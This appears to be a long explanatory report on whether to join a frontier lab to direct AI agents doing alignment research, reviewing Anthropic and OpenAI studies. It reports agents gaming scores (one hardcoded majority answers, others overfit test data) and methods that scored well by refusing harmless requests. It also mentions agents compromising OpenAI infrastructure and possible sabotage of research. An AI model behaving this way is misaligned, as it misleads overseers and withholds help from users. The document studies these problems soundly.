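# Working inside a frontier AI lab to direct automated alignment research

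## The career argument and the terms it uses

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Many alignment researchers now expect AI systems to do most of it within a few years, on computers belonging to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people therefore argue that a handful of lab staff will tell the AI systems what to study and decide which results to believe, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should try to become one of those staff, and should start early.

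An early form of the job already exists. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model, Claude, studied how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Each copy had its own workspace, access to a shared forum for findings, and a server that scored the methods it submitted. The copies came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Over five days they did 800 hours of research in total, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

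The people in the experiment chose the problem because success could be measured by a single number. They gave each copy a different, deliberately vague hint about where to begin, since without hints the copies quickly settled on similar ideas. They found that prescribing a step-by-step workflow made the results worse. They also threw out entries that relied on cheating. One copy had noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it cut out the weak teacher and told the strong model to give that answer every time.

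A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks by itself in this way. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) expects safety researchers to move from doing projects to "steering a fleet of automated researchers". Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He says the person in charge of the fleet must define projects tightly enough for an agent to take them over, then evaluate the results. He pictures that person facing thousands of competing proposals, with little time to understand any of them before deciding, and agents that may be trying to game whatever measure the person relies on. The job people have in mind is roughly this, plus dividing a budget of computing power (compute) among the projects.

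How soon such posts will matter depends on when AI that can transform the economy and do most research arrives. The field calls estimates of this date "timelines". Short timelines put it within about five years, and long ones put it well over ten years away.

### Where the expectation came from

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a minimum viable product rather than a complete solution. In start-ups, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. For alignment, Leike suggested, it would be an AI system aligned well enough and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel.

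Two of Leike's reasons bear on what would be left for people to do. He thought judging alignment ideas was easier than inventing them, so someone who could not come up with a good one might still recognise the best of a hundred, or of a million, that a model had produced. He added that if people could not recognise a good proposal even with AI help, proposals written by humans would have the same problem. He also thought there were more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, so a lab that automated even part of the work could make progress on alignment by spending money on compute. Leike conceded the drawback that a system good at experimental alignment research may well already be speeding up machine learning in general, because the daily work of the two looks similar.

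OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to date and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems. Before trusting the automated researcher, the team would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them. It would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and worrying internal structure. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the team's tests detected them. OpenAI would run the researcher at large scale only after these steps, using it "to solve the rest of the problem", as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) put it.

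OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, but the plan spread. In February 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy…* (80,000 Hours, 2026) attributed it to every major AI company. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice, and Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.) OpenAI now has a broader target, an automated researcher that would work on AI in general, set its own research questions and need less human supervision. In September 2026 it reported strong progress towards building one by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Some people hope such a system would also find new ways to align AI, while many safety experts fear what else it would speed up.

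Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, starts from that fear in his case for automating alignment research, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which he set out a few months before joining Anthropic. He describes one feedback loop in which capable AI helps to build more capable AI, and another in which it helps people make AI safe. He worries that the first loop could speed up sharply while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives rough figures in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (80,000 Hours, 2026). Once AI can do AI research, he says, each company could deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might get something like five years of progress in one. Safety research still done by humans would then have one year to cope with five years' worth of new capability.

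In his second argument, which does not depend on speed, Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than any person that still does what people intend. Humans could work out how to build it unaided, or they could first build an AI that safely performs every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and then build the superintelligence with its help. This expert-level researcher is his stricter version of Leike's minimum viable product, which only had to speed the research up. Anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the expert-level researcher, which is no harder. So the assisted route is open whenever the unaided route is, and may be open even when the unaided route is not.

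Carlsmith accepts that human labour might suffice if alignment needs only a little work, or if companies and governments hold back capabilities for long enough. He would welcome such restraint but does not want to count on it. He also thinks automation could fail, because people may fail to evaluate the research, the agents may deliberately sabotage it, or the labs may not give it enough time, compute and staff. He distinguishes his milestone from hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in assuring the quality or safety of the research. Expert-level agents could do the research while people monitored it and intervened when they saw a problem.

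### The argument in seven premises

None of this is career advice yet. A lab could need automated alignment research badly and still have little use for one more employee. Getting from Carlsmith's conclusion to a decision about where to work takes several further claims, and the whole argument goes like this:

1. AI agents will soon do most alignment research.
2. That research will run mainly inside the frontier labs.
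3. While it runs, people's choice of what the agents study will still make a difference.
4. So will people's checking of what the agents produce.
5. A person inside a lab will have a real say in the choosing or the checking, and the lab could not simply have hired someone just as good instead.
6. A person who starts now can reach such a position in time.
7. If timelines turn out to be long, the choice will still have been a tolerable one.

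*Therefore*, someone with the right abilities who wants to reduce AI risk should try to get inside a frontier lab now.

According to the argument, the job offers leverage, which is how much a person's decisions change the total research done compared with what would have happened without them. Someone who directs ten thousand agents has enormous power over research but almost no leverage if the next candidate would have directed them in the same way.

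The conclusion also changes depending on which premise is false. If agents do most of the research but universities and non-profits can run them just as well, the same ambition is a reason to work somewhere other than a lab. If agents become better than people at picking questions but people still catch errors that the agents miss, a lab job is worth having for someone who is good at checking, and strategic vision matters little. A long directing period, when agents do most of the research and people still choose and check it, gives a newcomer years to work up to a position of influence, while a short one mostly benefits people who already hold such positions.

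Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first six premises has an independent 80% chance of being true. Choosing and checking are alternatives, since either would give an insider something useful to do, so the chance that at least one of them still matters is 96%. The other four premises must all hold, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that both conditions are met is therefore about 39%, so someone fairly confident of every step should still think it more likely than not that the argument fails somewhere. That alone is not a reason to reject it, because a 39% chance of a great deal of leverage may be worth more than the certainty of a little.

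### Who holds it and where they disagree

People tend to hold parts of the argument. In Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), podcast host Nathan Labenz describes a closely related "people on the inside" argument, which he credits to the non-profit Redwood Research. According to this argument, the labs will build very powerful AI unless a treaty stops them, and a small number of employees who care about the right things and can act at critical moments may then hold some of the most influential positions anywhere. This version doesn't involve research agents and requires only that insiders have a real say.

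Todd, Labenz's guest in that episode, called the labs some of the best places in the world for technical alignment research, partly because a researcher there can see an idea through into the product. His short answer on whether to join one was still "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours is similarly torn. Its *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", which summarizes the case for arriving early. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says a lab job may be the best option for some readers but warns that some of these roles might be extremely harmful.

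Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI research and development is automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at any task done on a computer to arrive in the early 2030s. She also says AI might become very good at building better AI while remaining bad at safety research, a possibility that a forecast like Clark's does not cover. The labs would then have their warning but no useful AI labour to respond with.

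Commenters on Hobbhahn's essay disagreed about where to do this work. One thought that progress on automation requires frontier models and plenty of compute, so advised individuals to try joining a lab's safety team first. Another, who was raising money for an independent organisation, replied that outsiders get good models early enough, that funders could pay for the compute, and that plenty of people would go to the labs anyway. The last point is as much about replaceability as about location.

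People who otherwise agree are divided on how much human choice of direction will matter. Hobbhahn thinks that when projects become easy to carry out, choosing among them will become much more important, and he suggests that some researchers should already be writing proposals for future agents instead of running experiments. Anthropic took a different lesson from its nine agents, which is that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research judgement, the ability to tell in advance which questions and methods are worth pursuing. The bottleneck would then move to evaluation, and checking results would be the most valuable work.

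On how much influence an insider would have, Cotra points out that no company has committed to using a particular share of its AI labour for safety, and that the pressure to keep racing could be irresistible when the time comes. Joe Rogero goes further in *Several promising software engineers have asked me…*, an essay on whether to take a job at one of the labs. His test is whether an organisation can notice that its efforts are failing and stop scaling up its models until it understands them better. He thinks every major lab fails this test, and that the people who join one will probably come to fail it too.

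Timing gives people reasons both to join soon and to plan for the longer term. Cotra guesses that AI research will be automated perhaps twelve months before the arrival of superintelligence that nobody can control, which leaves latecomers little time to contribute. Todd thinks everyone should plan over at least five or ten years, and his scenarios range from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A job chosen because human-level AI could arrive by 2029 therefore has to be bearable even if progress stalls for decades.

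Todd also thinks the argument over lab jobs rarely gets settled largely because people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Those who think we will probably avoid one, and want to improve the odds, tend to favour working at a lab. Those who think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option, and they could accept all seven premises and still consider the job a mistake.

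## What AI agents have achieved in alignment research that can be scored

The argument's first premise is that AI agents will soon do most alignment research. The best evidence for it comes from scorable problems, where a computer can measure success, for example with a benchmark. On these problems, an agent can try an idea, get a score and try again hundreds of times without waiting for a person to judge its work.

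In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work (deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work (making a particular AI system better behaved). He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for today's AI. In two large studies that Anthropic ran in 2026, agents did experiments and direct work after people had settled the conceptual questions.

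### Learning from a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the weak-teacher experiment that nine copies of Claude carried out in April 2026. The student was an open model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the teacher had half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student never saw the correct labels. A student that simply copies its teacher also copies the mistakes. But a larger model has already learned a good deal about what makes a reply good, and the right method might use the poor labels to bring out what it has learned.

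The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

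Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The two efforts were very unequal. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for seven days would work 112. The agents were free to invent new methods, while the people were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 probably comes from choosing methods this way.

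A better check is to test the methods on data that played no part in finding them. The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding problems, where the model had to judge whether an answer was correct. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much poorer for code.

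One method was also tested on Claude Sonnet 4, with the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. The method uses the strong model's answers before training to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. The agents' program puts each question to the untrained strong model in several wordings and records which answer it favours and how consistently. It combines these results with the teacher's labels to estimate the probability that each label is right, trains the student on those probabilities, then repeats the estimate with the improved student. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4, its best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise.

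Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but a different method scored 0.97, and the study includes no production test of that one. The researchers think the trial failed because Sonnet's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect their measurement, since it used only a one-word choice between A and B and didn't let the model reason first. They may well be right. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, and a method that works only on the small model where an agent found it is of little use to a lab.

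### Repairing faults in a model

Developers also need to correct specific kinds of misbehaviour, and agents have had more practical success with this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) automated a simple version. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent guesses what triggers the behaviour, writes harmful requests to test each guess along with similar but harmless ones, and sets some of the guesses aside for a final test. Another agent trains the model repeatedly, changing the settings and the mix of data each time.

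On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, A3 cut the score on an outside test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 68% to 42%. Scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. Results on a Llama model were weaker, because the agent used 85% of its training budget to preserve the model's general abilities. People had chosen the training technique in advance, so the agents chose only the data and settings.

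In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents much more freedom. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could use almost any training technique to repair any of ten faults. For each fault, the authors picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. They gave the agents three to five benchmarks to work on and held one back.

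| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was new in the held-back test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Users who push back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | An unseen family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | An agent using tools |
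| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
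| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | A different regulation, the GDPR |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

### How the August study kept score

The score for each benchmark resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result:

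closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before any repair, and the optimum is 1. The closed fraction is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one whose score has not changed, and negative for one whose score has fallen.

The agents then had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. An agent therefore can't score well by improving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Take three benchmarks with baselines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. A method that raises the first two scores to 0.9 and leaves the third at 0.4 has closed fractions of 0.8, 0.75 and 0. Their ordinary average is 0.52, but their geometric mean is 0 because one of the fractions is 0. If the method also raised the third score to 0.46, closing a tenth of that gap, the geometric mean would be about 0.39. A method that closed 0.4 of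 the gap on every benchmark would do slightly better.

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks was worthwhile. They gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the team closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but the average effect of their winning methods on the other benchmarks was close to zero. The agents are very good at raising the score they are given, so people have to choose benchmarks whose scores are hard to raise with methods that don't generalize.

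### What the agents did, and how well it worked

Each run began with four AI agents surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, searched the web, picked a method and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results. A monitoring model checked that the agent's code matched the paper. Once the monitor approved, the agent trained the small target model for about half an hour on one GPU (a chip used for AI computing). A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the score and code for the other four to use. The rules banned training data written by the agents or by any larger model, so an agent could not succeed just by teaching the target model to imitate Claude.

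Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, with sycophancy the lowest. The agents mostly refined published techniques instead of looking for new ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier human work.

Their best method for reducing deception, an example of this refinement, trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. A model trained only in this way might learn to contradict whatever the user adds, so the agent built pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a false statement or a true one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one. In that run, the method closed 82% of the gap.

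The repairs mostly worked in other tests too. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the unrepaired model on the held-back benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then took the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still worked. They also audited the repaired models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the worst response from 1 to 10. This was the cleanest test because nobody had used Petri to select the methods in these ten runs. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation.

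The Petri audits also give a reason not to read too much into the very top scores. For deception, the unrepaired model averaged 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top seems to have added very little safety, though the authors audited only four methods for each of two failures and treat the question as open.

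The repairs also weakened some of the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But these tests were short, so a method could lose around 11 to 13 points before failing. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of those drops could be noise, but all ten are hard to explain that way. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the arithmetic score by ten points. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's phrase "largely preserving" is more accurate. The study's earlier title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized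 failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline consists of 30 ideas from 28 researchers. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The study team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

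The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a single idea that took a person the full eight hours.

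But each person described one method, handed it over and never saw its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per run and learned from each. The geometric mean makes this handicap worse, because an idea that helps a lot on two benchmarks and slightly hurts a third scores zero. Only the agents could notice this and revise the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

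The agents' score is also too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would still be about eight points too high. The held-back benchmarks and the audits guard against this error in the evidence that the repairs work at all. They don't correct the comparison with humans, which uses the same scores the agents were trying to raise.

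Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. This comparison needs care because the 85% is what the agents' best methods achieved, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average for six researchers' ideas, good and bad. The summary also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That puts that proposal above 60%, which is impressive for someone working blind. The proposal used the same basic approach as the agents' winner, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

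Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods on a scale people cannot match, and people would refine what the agents find. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at frontier labs may have more time, resources and incentive to come up with good ideas. The study doesn't show how the same 28 people would have done with two days, a GPU and a score after every attempt. The agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas.

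### Larger models, and a stronger Claude

Repairing one fault can make another worse, which the main experiment could not detect because it treated each fault separately. Two larger trials, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, therefore targeted ten kinds of behaviour at once. Some of these overlapped with the earlier experiment, and others, such as encouraging self-harm, were new. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, each with eight high-end GPUs. This time the score came from Petri, and the average fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger.

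The ten goals were fairly compatible with one another, but they conflicted with helpfulness. Some methods scored far higher than the eventual winners by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had added a check that rejected these methods. Without it, the agents would have delivered a model that was safe mainly because it refused to help. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed the check scored 21.6, and the best rejected method scored 48.

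More searching didn't always help either. The agents found the winning method for the 72-billion-parameter model 80 hours before the run ended, then made 112 more submissions without beating it.

In the trial most relevant to a frontier lab, Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. This is closer to the situation the plan is meant for, in which today's AI helps align a more capable successor. But the early Opus was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

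The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it.

The result is striking, but the agent chose its data to do well on the same audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That procedure, however, has to produce a model that behaves well in a much wider range of situations, including many that nobody listed. The experiment also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a real model would have to go through.

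In April, people took an idea that agents had found on a tiny model and tried to make it work on Sonnet 4, a production model. The attempt failed, perhaps because the idea came from such a small model. In August, the agent experimented on the Opus model itself. Wen and colleagues had warned that ideas from small models might do worse than ideas found directly on large ones. If they are right, this sort of research will need access to large models and enough computing power to train them many times.

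### Extensions by other groups

Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to build on this work. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, repeats the repair in rounds. In each round, the system attacks the current model with several jailbreaking methods and keeps the attacks that succeed. It runs small trials of different ways to train against them, then tries the most promising at full scale. The resulting model replaces the current one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse many more harmless requests.

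They tested four models against a multi-turn attack held out of training. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. The same attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant frontier model in their comparison. The system also beat A3 on most of the safety tests. ReSI extends the August study but does not repeat it. Its agents have less freedom because they choose and combine training methods from a list that people supplied, which includes A3's approach. Anthropic has released the code for both of its studies, so other groups could check the original results directly.

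### Where the scores come from

Every success so far depended on someone first building a good test. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers. They checked that the official answers were correct and that bad responses reflected the behaviour being tested, since a small model can also fail by misunderstanding the test. They also had to choose a suitable model for each failure and work out which shortcuts to forbid.

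Some alignment failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents then have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has been working on its own for days. The August agents could try about 150 methods per run because each one took half an hour to train. If every trial took a day, five agents would get through ten in the same 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

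People are turning more of the field into scorable problems. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for example, has 20 tasks in which an agent searches inside a model for the features that correspond to a given concept, which is part of understanding how models work. Premise 1 becomes stronger as more of these problems become scorable. When a fault already has a good benchmark, agents can now do most of the search for a repair. Such work does not make up most of alignment research. The rest includes problems that nobody can score reliably, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors.

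Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it hoped to get around this. If agents found a way to train a strong model well from poor supervision, the lab could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree. People would supply imperfect judgements, and the agents would learn to make better ones. The method would have to work across many kinds of task and on the largest models. The only such method Anthropic has tried on a production model made no measurable difference.

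## Why most automated alignment research may run inside the labs

Most of the repairs in the August study did not require a frontier lab, because the agents ran on a released version of Claude and worked on models that anyone can download. Only the trials on Sonnet 4 and the early version of Opus 4.8 depended on Anthropic, because nobody else could train those models.

Premise 2 is that most automated alignment research will still run inside the labs. Anthropic repeated its long-held view that effective safety research requires "close contact with frontier AI systems" when it presented the research agenda of its in-house institute. Anthropic builds such systems, so it has an interest in believing this. Compared with an outsider, an employee may have more compute, earlier access to new models, access to the models' weights (their trained parameters) and training runs, and knowledge of unpublished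 facts about how the company made them. An outsider with enough money can rent compute, but getting the rest requires either waiting or the lab's permission.

### Compute

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If, for illustration, a quarter of the $10 billion went on R&D, even a 6% share for safety work would be $150 million in three months.

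That estimate covers one week at one company. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor guide to effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives no overall share for safety. It discloses only that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) experiments on OpenAI's newest class of models, Astra, went to testing safety and security improvements. Those weeks were hardly typical, because OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Neither company's figure measures the share of the agents' labour that goes to safety.

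Many kinds of alignment research are cheap compared with these budgets. The April experiment cost about $18,000. The larger August trials used 96 high-end GPUs for a week on each model, or roughly 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $48,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. A well-funded non-profit can pay that, but it can't afford to train a frontier model twice, changing one thing the second time to see whether the model becomes more honest. Only a lab has the compute for such an experiment, or for repeatedly tuning a method on full-sized models.

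For now there is plenty of compute to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It also says the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, by which time agents will be doing most of the research if the career argument is right.

A job at a lab doesn't guarantee a researcher much of its compute either, because safety projects compete with the company's other uses for GPUs. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

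### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Running the agents also takes compute. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the total working time of OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, it was about three times the staff's working time.

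OpenAI published newer figures in November in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026). Those figures appear in the table as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier in 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day |
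| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Tasks of two to four human hours, finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours, finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The increase in spending fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile was already spending more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) took this gap as a sign that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them sparingly. That seems to have changed quickly. According to the November report, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. *OpenAI claims AI agents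 now complete nearly half…* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day.

At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000. OpenAI doesn't have to pay its own list prices, but an outside researcher has to pay them or persuade a lab to donate the usage, as labs have done for METR (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that large budgets for running models, combined with early access to them, could compound a lab's lead in research. OpenAI's staff value the agents enough that, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

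Success depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). All of these numbers describe research in general at one company. In the September report, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An agent that can watch a training run is useful to an alignment team, but its success at that task is weak evidence that it could work out whether a model is deceiving people.

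### Agent runtime and research progress

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 3.1 figure counts only how long the agents run. It therefore doesn't show that research has tripled or more. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake adds one workday to the total, just like an agent that solves the problem. In interviews, OpenAI's own researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement.

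The success rates are closer to what matters, but they also have problems. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed during the year. Suppose half of the tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half were serving code, with 25%, for an overall rate of 52%. If researchers learned to give the agents three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the overall rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Better models surely explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%, but nobody can tell from these numbers how much.

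People still steered the agents a good deal. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. When OpenAI asked staff where a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from, they credited people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, staff said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

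Even perfect agents would speed up research by less than they speed up the tasks they do. A project might need six days of coding and running experiments and four days of choosing questions, waiting for compute and interpreting results. If agents did the six days' work ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 days instead of ten, which is only about twice as fast. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of researchers' time.

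By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July work records, and Claude did much of the rating. The index measures who does the work, so the 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is the success rate of delegated work.

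In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a March poll of 130 of its research staff. The median respondent guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

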